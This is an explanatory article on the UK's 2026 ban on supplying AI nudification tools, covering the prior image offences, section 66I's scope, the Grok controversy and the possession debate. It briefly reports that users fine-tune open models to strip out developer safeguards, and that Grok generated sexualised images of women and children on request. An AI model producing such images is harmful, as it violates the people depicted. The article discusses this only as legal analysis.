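# The UK ban on AI nudification apps: the December 2025 plan and the offence that followed

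## The tools, the earlier offences and the December 2025 announcement

Under the United Kingdom's ban on AI nudification apps, it is a criminal offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool that generates fake intimate images of people. The government announced the ban on 18 December 2025, in its strategy on violence against women and girls. Parliament enacted it as section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and it has been in force since 29 June 2026. Earlier laws dealt with people who make or share such images, and the new offence deals with those who provide the tools. There has been dispute from the start over which tools the ban covers and whether it can reach providers abroad.

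A nudification tool alters a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears naked or in a sexual act. The user provides the photograph and a generative AI model creates the body. Some tools are phone apps, websites or bots inside a messaging service. Others are AI models used without any of these. Theodora Skeadas of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems for harmful behaviour, said in *Generative AI fuels alarming surge in intimate image abuse* (2026) that people download an open model, run it on their own machines and train it further for this purpose, which bypasses any safeguards its developer built in.

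### The law of England and Wales before the ban

Parliament legislated against "revenge porn", the sharing of intimate pictures without consent, often by a former partner, in section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*. The section made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person in it, intending to cause that person distress. The maximum sentence was two years, as the barristers' chambers 5RB noted in *Criminal Justice and Courts Act receives Royal Assent*.

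This offence did not cover fabricated images. Under section 35(5), a picture did not count as private and sexual if it was so only because somebody had altered it or combined it with something else. Examples in the explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* include a non-sexual photograph altered to make it sexual, which is what a nudification tool produces. They also include a non-sexual photograph of a person merged with a sexual photograph in which that person never appeared, which describes a face swap. Someone who used software to undress a colleague in a holiday photograph and posted the result to humiliate her therefore committed no offence under section 33. Police and prosecutors tried harassment, stalking and malicious communications laws instead, with only intermittent success, according to the criminal solicitor Danielle Reece-Greenhalgh in *Deepfakes and the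 criminal law*.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* repealed section 33 and replaced it with section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new sharing offence has been in force since 31 January 2024. It covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, and the words "appears to show" extend it to fakes. An intimate state includes a sexual act, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, even where underwear or see-through clothing covers them. There is an exception for what people ordinarily see in public.

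A person commits the basic sharing offence by intentionally sharing an image without the consent of the person shown and without a reasonable belief in that consent. Prosecutors no longer have to prove an intention to cause distress, a requirement that had kept prosecutions low, according to a view reported by the barristers' chambers 5KBW. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison, a fine or both, but a defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence. The maximum rises to two years if the sender meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. Threatening to share an image also carries up to two years, and the prosecution need not prove that the image exists.

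It was still legal to make a fake nude of an adult without sharing it. This was deliberate, as the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, had advised against a "making" offence because it would be hard to enforce and a sharing offence would cover the worst consequences. Campaigners replied that the mere existence of such an image leaves its subject feeling violated, and ministers came to agree. Reece-Greenhalgh recounts that the government first planned to put a creation offence in the Crime and Policing Bill, then moved it to a data bill already before the Lords to save time.

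The result was section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under the heading *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*. It introduced the term "purported intimate image", meaning an image that looks like a photograph or film of a real adult in an intimate state but is not one, or not only one. The creation offence has two limbs:

- **Creating.** A person commits the offence by intentionally creating such an image of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do. Retouching a real intimate photograph does not count if the edit exposes nothing new and adds no new person.
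- **Requesting.** Asking for such an image is an offence on the same terms, whether or not anyone ever makes it and wherever in the world the person asked may be. Accepting an offer can amount to a request.

Neither limb requires a bad motive. Each carries a maximum of six months in prison, a fine or both, and allows a defence of reasonable excuse. The Secretary of State must review that defence within two years of commencement. Prosecutors must start a case within six months of obtaining sufficient evidence and within three years of the offence.

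Reece-Greenhalgh, writing while section 138 was still a bill, expected few charges. Parliament had not defined "creation", so police who find a fake on a suspect's phone may have to show that he made it rather than received it. Because the creator may be the only person who ever sees the picture, she thought most cases would surface only when officers searched a device for some other reason. She also worried about teenage boys who experiment with the software and need education more than prison. The enforcement problem seems the more serious objection here because it is a reason to target suppliers, who must be visible enough to find customers.

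The creation offence was also not yet in force when the government announced the ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, but the section creating the offence needed separate regulations to bring it into force. Asked in the Lords about the delay, the justice minister Baroness Levitt said the government needed time to manage the effects of the change (*Intimate Image Abuse*, 2026). By then, ministers had signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which set the start date as 6 February 2026.

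A separate, older and much harsher law covers images of children. Section 1 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it an offence to take, make or distribute an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning anyone under 18. Prosecutors treat an AI-generated picture as a pseudo-photograph if it would pass for a photograph when printed, according to the Crown Prosecution Service guidance *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*. The courts have held that downloading a file or opening an email attachment can count as "making" an image. The child's consent is not a defence, apart from a narrow exception for photographs of a spouse or civil partner over 16, and the prosecution need not prove that the defendant wanted to cause distress. The maximum sentence is ten years for the section 1 offences and five for simple possession, which is an offence under a 1988 Act, according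 to Kangs Solicitors' *Indecent Images*. Lawtons' *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?* confirms that running a child's photograph through a nudification tool falls under this law.

Even AI models that offenders had tuned to produce child abuse images were "not currently illegal", according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Ministers had already put a separate offence against these models into the Crime and Policing Bill. The offence covers the whole UK, includes possession, and carries up to five years in prison.

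Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own criminal law, and both differ on images of adults. In Scotland it is an offence to disclose an intimate image, including an altered one, but only if the person disclosing it intends to cause fear, alarm or distress or is reckless about doing so. Northern Ireland's law on sharing intimate images does not cover altered ones. Neither has an offence of creating such images, though both governments are considering one, according to *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images ('Deepfakes')*, a guide from SWGfL, the charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline.

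### One fake image and the people behind it

Suppose that on 18 December 2025 a man in Leeds paid an app to undress a photograph of a woman he worked with, then sent the result to his friends. He could be charged with the sharing offence, which carries a maximum of six months in prison, or two years if the prosecution proved that he meant to humiliate her. Any friend who forwarded the picture without her consent could face the same charge. The man would face no charge for producing it. If he had waited until 6 February 2026, he would also have committed the creation offence when he ordered the image. If the woman had been 17, the 1978 Act would have applied on either date, and friends who kept the picture could also have been charged.

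The app's maker sold the undressing service, but none of the listed offences fits him. He sent nothing to the friends. The app gave the finished image to its customer, and the Online Safety Act counts giving or showing a picture to anyone as sharing it, but an app maker would presumably have relied on section 66D(3), which exempts the provider of an internet service through which an image passes. Prosecutors might also have considered the general offences of encouraging or assisting crime in the Serious Crime Act 2007. Those depend on what the maker intended or believed about a customer's crime, and in December 2025 the only crime here was sending the image, which happened after the app had made it.

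The prosecution's position improved only a little when the creation offence came into force. The customer's order was now a crime, but Parliament had ruled out convicting anyone under sections 45 or 46 of the 2007 Act for encouraging or assisting the requesting limb. A case based on the creating limb would still have needed proof of the maker's state of mind about his customers. Someone in Leeds could therefore commit an offence by placing an order with an app, even one based abroad, but there was no offence aimed specifically at the business that advertised the service, took the payment and delivered the picture.

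### What ministers announced

The ban appears as action 1(e) in the Home Office's *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (2025), the action plan that accompanied the main strategy. The government commits to banning "nudification apps and other tools designed to create synthetic non-consensual intimate images", and to targeting the firms and individuals "providing and supplying such tools". The main strategy, the Home Office's *Freedom from violence and abuse* (2025), uses nearly the same wording and reports that more than 290 such tools were identified in 2025. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, called the proposed ban "world-leading" in her foreword to the strategy's chapter on prevention.

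Ministers used stronger language in the UK government's press notice of the same day, *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy* (VAWG stands for violence against women and girls). Kendall said she was introducing a new offence covering nudification apps so that "those who profit from them or enable their use" would feel the full force of the law. Jess Phillips, the minister for safeguarding, said that the apps "are not used for harmless pranks" and that people who create or supply them would face real consequences. The government also promised in the notice that police would be able to target those who "design and supply" the tools.

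These phrases do not all describe the same offence. The action plan covers people who provide and supply the tools, and the press notice adds those who design them. Kendall's "enable their use" could include an app store or a payment company. The word "designed" in action 1(e) leaves it unclear whether the offence would cover a general-purpose AI model or chatbot that can also produce intimate images. The word "non-consensual" leaves it unclear whether a tool would be covered if its owner claimed that every customer had permission. None of the three documents contained a definition that would settle these points.

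The published papers gave no penalty, start date or named bill for the ban on nudification tools. The nearest thing to a deadline was the period of the whole action plan, 2026 to 2029. Ministers were more specific about other measures in the same strategy, and had already tabled amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill to ban pornography depicting strangulation. They firmly intended to ban nudification tools but, as far as those papers show, had no draft text. The press notice also said that the government had "already legislated" against creating sexual deepfakes. This was correct, but victims could not use that law for another seven weeks.

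Alongside the ban, ministers promised in action 1(f) that children in the UK would no longer be able to take, send or view nude pictures. At that stage, they planned to achieve this by working with technology companies. Talks with Apple and Google fell short of what the government wanted, and on 9 September 2026 it announced, in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, legislation to require devices to block such pictures by default unless the user proves they are an adult.

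The missing text for the nudification ban arrived about two months after the announcement. Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, presented it as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was by then well advanced in the Lords. They credited the strategy and also an earlier amendment from Baroness Bertin, a peer who had reviewed the regulation of pornography for the government. The main dates are these:

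- **18 December 2025:** Ministers publish the strategy and announce the ban.
- **6 February 2026:** The creation offence comes into force in England and Wales.
- **23 February 2026:** The government tables the supply offence, with a maximum sentence of three years.
- **29 April 2026:** The Crime and Policing Act receives Royal Assent, as the law firm Kingsley Napley notes in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).
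- **29 June 2026:** Section 99, which contains the supply offence, comes into force.
- **15 October 2026:** Police receive non-statutory guidance on the offence, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

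## The case for banning the tools as well as the images

For more than a year before the announcement, campaigners had argued that laws against individual users would not be enough while anyone could buy the tools to make a fake nude. Internet Matters, a non-profit that advises families on online safety, made an early call for a ban in its 2024 report *The new face of digital abuse*.

Supporters argue that the tools have no legitimate use. "Their existence is a scandal", wrote Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England (2025). Lawful use is possible, since an adult may undress their own photograph, or somebody else's with permission, but the sellers do not seem to be building their businesses on it. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks online harms, found that some articles promoting the tools open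 by advertising the power to undress women, even though they tell readers to use the tools only on themselves or with permission. It also found sites that promised to undress "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends". Many of the tools do not work on male bodies.

Supporters also argue that the sellers have made this abuse cheap and easy enough for schoolchildren. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, found that new customers could often produce an image within minutes and get the first few free. Further images started at $1.99, and by 2026 some services charged as little as $1 an image. Without such a service, customers would have had to find, download and run an AI model themselves. This is probably the best reason to target suppliers, because they mostly sell convenience, and a 13-year-old depends on that more than a determined adult does. Of the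 163 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from the UK on 1 April 2026, two checked that users were adults, 61 asked them to click "yes", and the other 100 did neither. Internet Matters reported that when someone used such tools on dozens of girls at a Spanish school, some as young as 12, the developers said they had meant to "make people laugh".

The third argument is that harm begins before anybody shares a picture. A girl in one of the focus groups that Internet Matters drew on for a report said of fake nudes, "There could literally be one out right now and no one could know." In a survey for the same report, 55% of teenagers said that a fake nude of them would be worse than a real one, and 12% disagreed. Those who thought it worse explained that they would have had no part in making it, might never learn who had, and could not count on others to see that it was fake.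 But the survey question was about an image "created and shared", so the results don't separate the harm of making a picture from the harm of sharing it. The focus groups are better evidence for this argument.

Finally, convicting a user removes only one of the seller's customers. In Progressive Britain's *To Deliver on Targets of Halving VAWG in a Decade*, Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, compared the law to a ban on possessing zombie knives that left shops free to sell them. The law on images of adults was narrower than such a ban, because it did not cover the tool at all. Sellers meanwhile advertised openly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudification tools aimed at UK users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, although Meta, which owns both, had committed to acting against such promotion.

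### From the Commissioner's report to the announcement

The campaign gained official backing in April 2025, when the Children's Commissioner, Rachel de Souza, published *One day this could happen to me* (2025). Her staff reviewed existing research, checked how easy the tools were to find, and held focus groups with children in their schools. Girls told them they were doing less online so that nobody would have a picture of them to alter. The report compared this to the rule of not walking home alone at night. In a later statement on the Crime and Policing Bill, de Souza wrote that some girls would rather stay off the internet entirely, and stressed that this was not limited to victims. Focus groups can show how girls think about a risk but not how many have withdrawn, and the campaign has not produced a figure.

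The Children's Commissioner made four main recommendations:

- ban "bespoke" nudification apps, meaning those built for the purpose;
- place a legal duty on developers of generative AI to test their products for this risk to children and reduce it;
- give children an effective way to have fake sexual images of themselves removed from the internet;
- recognise such images, and the services that make them, as violence against women and girls.

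She also wanted schools to teach children about the tools, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *Children's Commissioner for England calls for more legislation* (2025). The regulator Ofcom replied that it would consult on further measures, including some against child sexual abuse involving AI.

Ministers did not accept the first recommendation. Their department pointed to the offences it already planned against AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material, according to the BBC's *Call for ban on AI apps creating naked images of children*. De Souza's spokesman replied that there should be no nudifying apps of any kind. Hardly any seller advertises a tool for undressing children. Internet Matters found that most of the sites forbid it in their terms, but users easily get round these rules. A law confined to tools designed for child abuse would therefore miss many of the apps that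 pupils were using on their classmates.

Asato pressed for the wider ban through amendments in Parliament and in a July 2025 LabourList article, *Nudification apps facilitate digital sexual assault*. Baroness Bertin led the effort in the Lords. In her review of pornography, she had argued for holding online material to the standards that already applied to DVDs and magazines, and she tabled the review's recommendations as amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. She also tabled an amendment to ban nudification software, and the Children's Commissioner urged peers to support it.

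The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed, campaigned alongside them for months. Technology companies provide part of its funding. In its *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025), published on the day of the government's announcement, its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said the apps "have no reason to exist as a product". Ministers had moved in less than eight months from banning tools for child abuse to banning nudification tools in general.

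### What the figures count

Campaigners supported these arguments with numbers, and several of those numbers measure something other than what readers might suppose.

The least reliable figure is a count of 276,149 sexual deepfakes on one website in 2023. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), an academic study of the best-known sexual deepfake site, found about 43,000 videos there in November 2023. A press analysis from the same year, kept in the AI Incident Database, put the two largest sites at 44,000 videos each. It is hard to believe that a single site had six times as many. The figure probably comes from a 2024 report by the campaign My Image My Choice, which Internet Matters cites for "over 275,000" sexual deepfake videos across the internet. If so, it is a worldwide total, and it covers videos on public sites, whereas a picture made with a nudification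 tool may never leave a phone or a group chat.

The figure of 24 million visitors comes from Lakatos, who used data from the traffic-analysis firm Similarweb to estimate how many unique visitors the websites of 34 providers had worldwide in September 2023. Not every visitor necessarily made an image, and the estimate may count someone who tried several sites more than once. Internet Matters repeated the figure but gave the date as September 2024.

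In a newer and higher estimate, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 websites that together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The market has probably grown, but the difference between the two counts does not measure that growth, because the later one included face-swap sites, image editors and clothes-changing tools that people can misuse. It averages about 220,000 visitors a site, compared with roughly 700,000 in 2023. The study also has rare data on British use. The ten busiest sites had 161 million visits from December to February, and 3.1 million of those, just under 2%, appeared to come from the UK.

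Figures on children in the UK come mainly from Report Remove, a service that under-18s can use to report nude or sexual images of themselves and have them taken down. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs it with the helpline Childline. Since 2025 children have been able to state on the form that they believe an image is fake. The 19% figure that the IWF published with the announcement is the share who did so in reports where its analysts had confirmed illegal imagery. Two later IWF releases extend the series. *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the counts of suspected fakes up to the end of June 2026.

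| Period | All reports with suspected fakes | Confirmed reports with suspected fakes |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | not published | 161 of 846 (19%) |
| All of 2025 | 397 of 1,894 (21%) | 221 of 1,175 (19%) |
| January to June 2026 | 420 | 268 |

"Confirmed" here means that the analysts judged the picture to be illegal. The child reports whether it was fake, and the category includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Confirmed reports with suspected fakes came in at more than twice the monthly rate of 2025, though part of the rise may reflect heavier use of the service. Reports of all kinds grew by 66% in 2025, and without a total for 2026 nobody can calculate whether the share of fakes has gone up.

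The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts also found 8,029 AI-generated abuse images and videos online in 2025, and girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images they assessed, according to the Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that analysts found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Much of this material may come from models that offenders run and train themselves, so these counts are a poor guide to how many people use nudification apps.

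None of these counts can show whether the ban works, which took effect on 29 June 2026. The Foundation's figures stop the next day, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue stopped measuring traffic in March. Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a follow-up to its 2023 work, monitored the services from August 2025 to March 2026, before the ban, and found them "tenacious and adaptive" under the laws then in force.

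Surveys reach children who never contact a helpline, but they tend to measure awareness. Asato wrote that over half a million children had "come into contact" with AI-generated sexual images. That figure is extrapolated from the 13% of 13- to 17-year-olds who told Internet Matters in June 2024 that they had some experience of a nude deepfake. About 6% had come across one online, 2% had sent or received one, and 5% had used an app or knew someone who had. The estimate includes teenagers who only knew someone who had used an app, so it is not a count of victims.

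Two other survey figures have the same limit. Girlguiding, the girls' youth organisation, found in 2025 that 26% of girls aged 13 to 18 had seen a sexual deepfake of a celebrity, a friend, a teacher or themselves. In a poll by Teacher Tapp, which surveys teachers in England, about one in ten secondary teachers knew of pupils at their school who had made sexual deepfake videos. One deepfake could account for many answers in either survey, because a whole year group might see it and every teacher in the school might hear of it.

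Asato also cited a 400% rise in this kind of content, once saying it was since 2017 and once that it was in the first half of 2025. Internet Matters, citing the campaign group Control AI, reports a rise of over 400% between 2022 and 2023. Asato's claim about the rise since 2017 looks like that figure with the wrong dates, while the 2025 claim may come from a different count.

The opinion figures are more reliable. The polling company Opinium asked 2,000 parents of children aged 3 to 17, and teenagers aged 13 to 17, whether "declothing apps and websites should be banned for everyone". Internet Matters reported that 84% of the teenagers and 80% of the parents agreed, and only about one in twenty of either group disagreed. But 81% of the teenagers and 82% of the parents also agreed with restricting the tools to adults. Most respondents evidently wanted something done, but they did not have to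 choose between a ban and an age limit. The survey also dates from June 2024, before Parliament had passed the creation offence. In a newer Savanta poll, reported in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% of UK adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design, which is a different demand from banning nudification tools.

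### The complaint that the strategy neglected adults

SWGfL, whose helpline works with adults, wanted the tools banned but was unhappy with the accompanying government strategy, which it thought was mostly about children. SWGfL's *Violence Against Women and Girls Strategy* reported that mentions of "children" outnumbered those of "adults" by ten to one in the government's strategy and seven to one in the action plan. Nearly 40% of the action plan's gender-related references concerned children.

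Word counts are weak evidence because, as SWGfL itself observed, the documents usually call adult women "women and girls", "victims" or "survivors", which a search for "adults" misses. SWGfL's stronger complaint was that the plans for children had schools and children's services to carry them out, while an adult who wanted a fake picture taken down still depended on voluntary schemes that often failed. SWGfL regretted the rejection of two proposals from the Conservative peer Baroness Owen, a register of intimate images shared without consent and a global clearing centre, which it thought would have made removal faster. It also asked whether the ban would cover open-source tools and overseas providers.

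The Children's Commissioner welcomed the ban but had nearly the opposite worry, that too much of the strategy would protect only girls of 16 or over. Children's charities had shared that fear before the strategy was published. Ten of them wrote to the Home Secretary in August 2025 to demand a firm response to the abuse of girls, and by October the government had confirmed that the strategy would cover child sexual abuse. Their success may explain some of the imbalance that SWGfL measured.

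Ministers do not appear to have responded directly to SWGfL's figures. In a written answer on intimate image abuse, Levitt cited the planned ban on nudification tools, which would protect adults too. She also said the government held no central data on how many recorded offences of threatening to share an intimate image involved deepfakes. There is no published series for adult victims like the one from Report Remove, which will make it harder to tell whether the ban is helping them.

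## Which tools the ban catches

In January 2026, before the government had published the ban's wording, critics feared it would be too narrow. Liz Kendall had told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee by letter that the ban would cover apps whose sole purpose was to make fake nudes without consent, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that this might leave out systems with many uses. SWGfL, which understood the test to be an app's "primary purpose", thought a company could get round it by bundling the undressing function with other tools and calling it a feature.

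Onwurah was thinking of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network, X. Early that month, people were using Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures and posting them on X. In *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, Kendall (2026) called the material vile and illegal, and said the Internet Watch Foundation had reported "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11. Other pictures reportedly showed women in bikinis, tied up and gagged, or bruised and covered in blood.

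X first limited the function to paying subscribers. Kendall called this "monetising abuse", and her Conservative shadow replied that subscribers' names and bank details would make it easier to identify anyone who misused it, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026). On 14 January X restricted image generation itself, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

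The episode made the ban's scope an urgent question because the pictures had come from Grok, a general-purpose system rather than a dedicated nudification app. Kendall's promise to MPs kept the strategy's word "designed", which left it unclear whether the ban would cover Grok. In February, critics quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026) still complained that the government's commitments applied only to products made specifically for nudification.

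### What section 66I covers

The clause that ministers tabled on 23 February is now section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, inserted by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A person commits the supply offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply "a thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The clause as tabled had no "sole purpose" or "primary purpose" test.

"Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The offence can therefore cover a phone app, the file that holds a trained AI model, or a website that runs the software on its own servers. A generator can either create the images or facilitate their creation, so the term probably includes an add-on that makes somebody else's model produce nudity. Because an offer is enough, a seller can commit the offence before having any customers, and the prosecution does not have to prove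 that anyone made an image.

A tool's purpose depends on what a reasonable person would think it is, "having regard to all the circumstances", so prosecutors do not have to prove what the developer intended. The Act lists no circumstances, but a tool's name, advertising, sample pictures and features would presumably count. Baroness Levitt told the Lords on 2 March that the offence would apply "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose" (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). That deals with SWGfL's loophole, because a photo editor with an "undress" button would be within the offence even if most customers only used it to remove backgrounds.

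A seller also cannot avoid the ban by saying that his customers use the tool only on photographs of themselves. Hanson and Levitt wrote that the offence covers these tools whether people use them for consensual or non-consensual images. A seller does have a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The Act does not list those steps. A rule in the terms of service would hardly be enough, since users of existing sites easily get round such rules. A seller who verified each customer's identity and refused photographs of anyone else might succeed. But because the defence requires all reasonable steps, the prosecution can point to any sensible precaution he left out.

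The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times the maximum for a customer who creates an image. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months also comes under the notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, any director, manager or similar officer who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty, though carelessness alone would not be enough.

Section 66J adds defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime or for the purposes of criminal proceedings, for members of the security and intelligence services, and for Ofcom's staff and those who assist its online safety work. It has no defence for academic research. A company that checks whether users can trick its chatbot into producing nudes probably does not need a defence, because it is not making a tool for producing them. A university team that built a working nudification tool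 to study how to detect its output would be in a weaker position.

Section 66K gives internet services a separate protection. It covers networks that merely carry or temporarily store data. It also covers a service that hosts something a user has uploaded, if the service did not know at the time that the upload was a generator and promptly removes it or disables access to it on finding out. The app maker in the Leeds example could not use this protection for his own tool.

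### Tools that make images of children

Holder, a partner at Kangs Solicitors, explains that section 66I takes its definition of a purported intimate image from section 66E, which requires the image to appear "to be of an adult". A tool that made only pictures of children would therefore fall outside the supply offence, but few tools are so limited. An app that undresses adults is covered even when pupils use it on their classmates.

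Tools for making child abuse images have their own offence, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which adds section 46A to the 2003 Act. It differs from the supply offence in several ways:

| | Supply offence (section 66I) | Child image-generator offence (section 46A) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Realistic fakes of an adult in an intimate state | Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, and some drawn or animated images |
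| Conduct | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | The same, and also possessing |
| Purpose | What a reasonable person would conclude | The tool is "for use" in making such images, with no reasonable-person test |
| Main defence | Took all reasonable steps against use without consent | For possession or supply, did not know or have cause to suspect what the tool was |
| Maximum sentence | Three years | Five years |
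| In force | 29 June 2026 | Not in force in late July 2026 |

The delay in the last row is odd, since ministers had planned the child offence long before they announced the wider ban. During the delay, a person who supplied a tool solely for making child abuse images could have fallen outside both offences. Prosecutors could still have used the general law on encouraging or assisting crime, which is easier to use here because making an indecent image of a child was already a crime.

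Possessing an ordinary nudification app is unlikely to be an offence under section 46A, even for a pupil who plans to use it on a classmate, because nobody made or adapted the app for images of children. Using it on the classmate would be a crime. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI generated child sexual abuse material (AI-CSAM)* describes digitally undressing classmates as one of the two situations practitioners generally encounter, and says that children who make such images can be prosecuted but may receive a youth caution instead.

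Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, had proposed a broader child offence. She told the Lords that the government had narrowed her proposal to files "deliberately and exclusively created" for child sexual abuse. The government had added a defence for authorised testers who check whether AI models can produce such material, but she objected that this was "permission, not obligation". Her Amendment 209 would have made companies assess the risk and act on it within 14 days. Lord Hanson replied that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act 2023 and create legal uncertainty.

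### The test applied to three tools

The ban clearly catches a website that advertises undressing. Its owner supplies a service, the advertisements are offers, and a reasonable person could hardly think the tool was for anything else. Requiring customers to get permission would not help the owner unless he also did something to enforce the requirement.

The ban is harder to apply to open models. Suppose a developer releases an image model for general use, and a hobbyist trains it further on nude photographs and posts the new version on a hosting site. The hobbyist has adapted and supplied it, but a purported intimate image has to look like a picture of a real person, and many people use such models to generate nudes of people who do not exist. If he demonstrated his version on photographs of real women, or trained it on the face of one of them, its purpose would be clear. If he described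 it as a model for artistic nudes and other people discovered that it also worked on photographs, two juries might well disagree about its purpose. He would also struggle with the defence, because he cannot control what strangers do with the file once they have copied it, so he would have to take any reasonable steps before releasing it.

The original developer probably commits no offence, because the hobbyist changed what the model was for. The hosting site is protected from liability until it knows what the file is. A specific complaint from a victim would probably give it that knowledge. It is less clear whether a general awareness that its users post such models would be enough.

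Critics worried most about general chatbots with weak filters, and these are also the tools the ban is least certain to catch. Kidron argued on 2 March that because the clause dealt with intention, it would catch a company that set out to undress people but not one that had failed to bother training its software properly. Levitt did not dispute that outcome. She answered that Parliament very rarely criminalises accidental acts and that regulation may be the better tool. She was told in reply that nobody is excused for accidentally poisoning children's food.

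Kidron's reading is slightly too generous to companies, because a company's intention is not decisive under the reasonable-person test. But "for use as a generator" must mean more than "capable of generating". A chatbot that produces a fake nude when somebody finds the right prompt is not obviously for that purpose. That could change if the company promoted revealing edits of photographs, or learned that thousands of users were undressing women and kept the function running for paying customers. A reasonable person might then conclude that the company was supplying the function for that use, and if its filters were weak, it would struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps. Prosecutors cannot test this on Grok's output from January 2026, because the offence did not exist until June. The Home Office guidance for police is non-statutory and would not settle the question for a court.

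A civil case may raise a similar question. In July 2026 Jess Asato, the MP who had campaigned for the ban, announced a claim against xAI over images that Grok had made of her. She wants an order under data protection law requiring xAI to delete them and install "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making more, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). The claim also cites the creation offence. The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* describes the central issue as whether a firm is directly responsible for what its system was designed to do. A ruling would not interpret section 66I, but it could show how far a judge would hold a chatbot's maker responsible for images that users request.

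### The dispute over possession

Baroness Bertin wanted the law to cover people who had nudification software as well as those who supplied it, and her Amendment 298 would have made it an offence for an adult to possess it. Kidron supported the amendment in the Lords on 9 December 2025, asking Parliament to act before the problem ruined schools, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. Because the amendment exempted under-18s, she also wanted a separate strategy for deepfakes in schools.

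Levitt objected that the amendment would not apply to the people who provide the tools, and that it would criminalise possession of legitimate tools, such as medical ones. The government announced its ban on supply nine days later. Her point about providers was a good reason to add a supply offence, but Parliament could have banned both possession and supply. The medical problem was a drafting problem, and section 66I has no medical exemption either. The maker of a program that shows a patient the likely result of breast surgery would have to rely on the reasonable-person test, or prove that they had taken all reasonable steps to ensure consent.

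Bertin returned on 2 March with Amendment 281A, which the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats supported. Levitt resisted it for new reasons, saying that the creation and sharing offences already covered what people did with the tools and that many users never had a copy of the software. A possession offence might therefore catch someone who downloaded the code but miss someone who got the same result from a website. Solicitor News reported that peers voted for the offence anyway.

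It went to the Commons as Lords amendment 505. On 14 April the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told MPs it would not make "a meaningful difference" because, again, people use many of these tools online, according to the Commons transcript in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Commons rejected it. Two days later Levitt asked the Lords to give way and thanked Bertin for supporting the government's approach, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records.

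The ministers' argument works well for websites and bots. It is much weaker for open models that people download and run at home, because those users possess the tool and may have no commercial supplier for police to pursue. Ministers had also accepted a possession offence for child image generators, although people can use those online too. They could reply that a tool for child abuse images has no lawful use, whereas an adult may lawfully undress a picture of himself. The lack of a possession offence probably makes little practical difference, since anyone who uses the software on another adult without consent commits the creation offence. A possession offence would have mattered most where police found the software but no pictures.

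### The power over chatbots

Ministers relied mainly on the Online Safety Act to regulate general chatbots. Kendall told MPs in January that the Act covered chatbots that search the live web or let users share content with one another, but that her officials had found gaps. The government therefore took a power in the Crime and Policing Act to extend the Online Safety Act by regulations. Jones said that chatbots such as Grok would then have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom. In *X marks the spot*, the law firm Macfarlanes said it expected the same duties to apply to ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. These are regulatory duties, so a company could break them without committing the supply offence.

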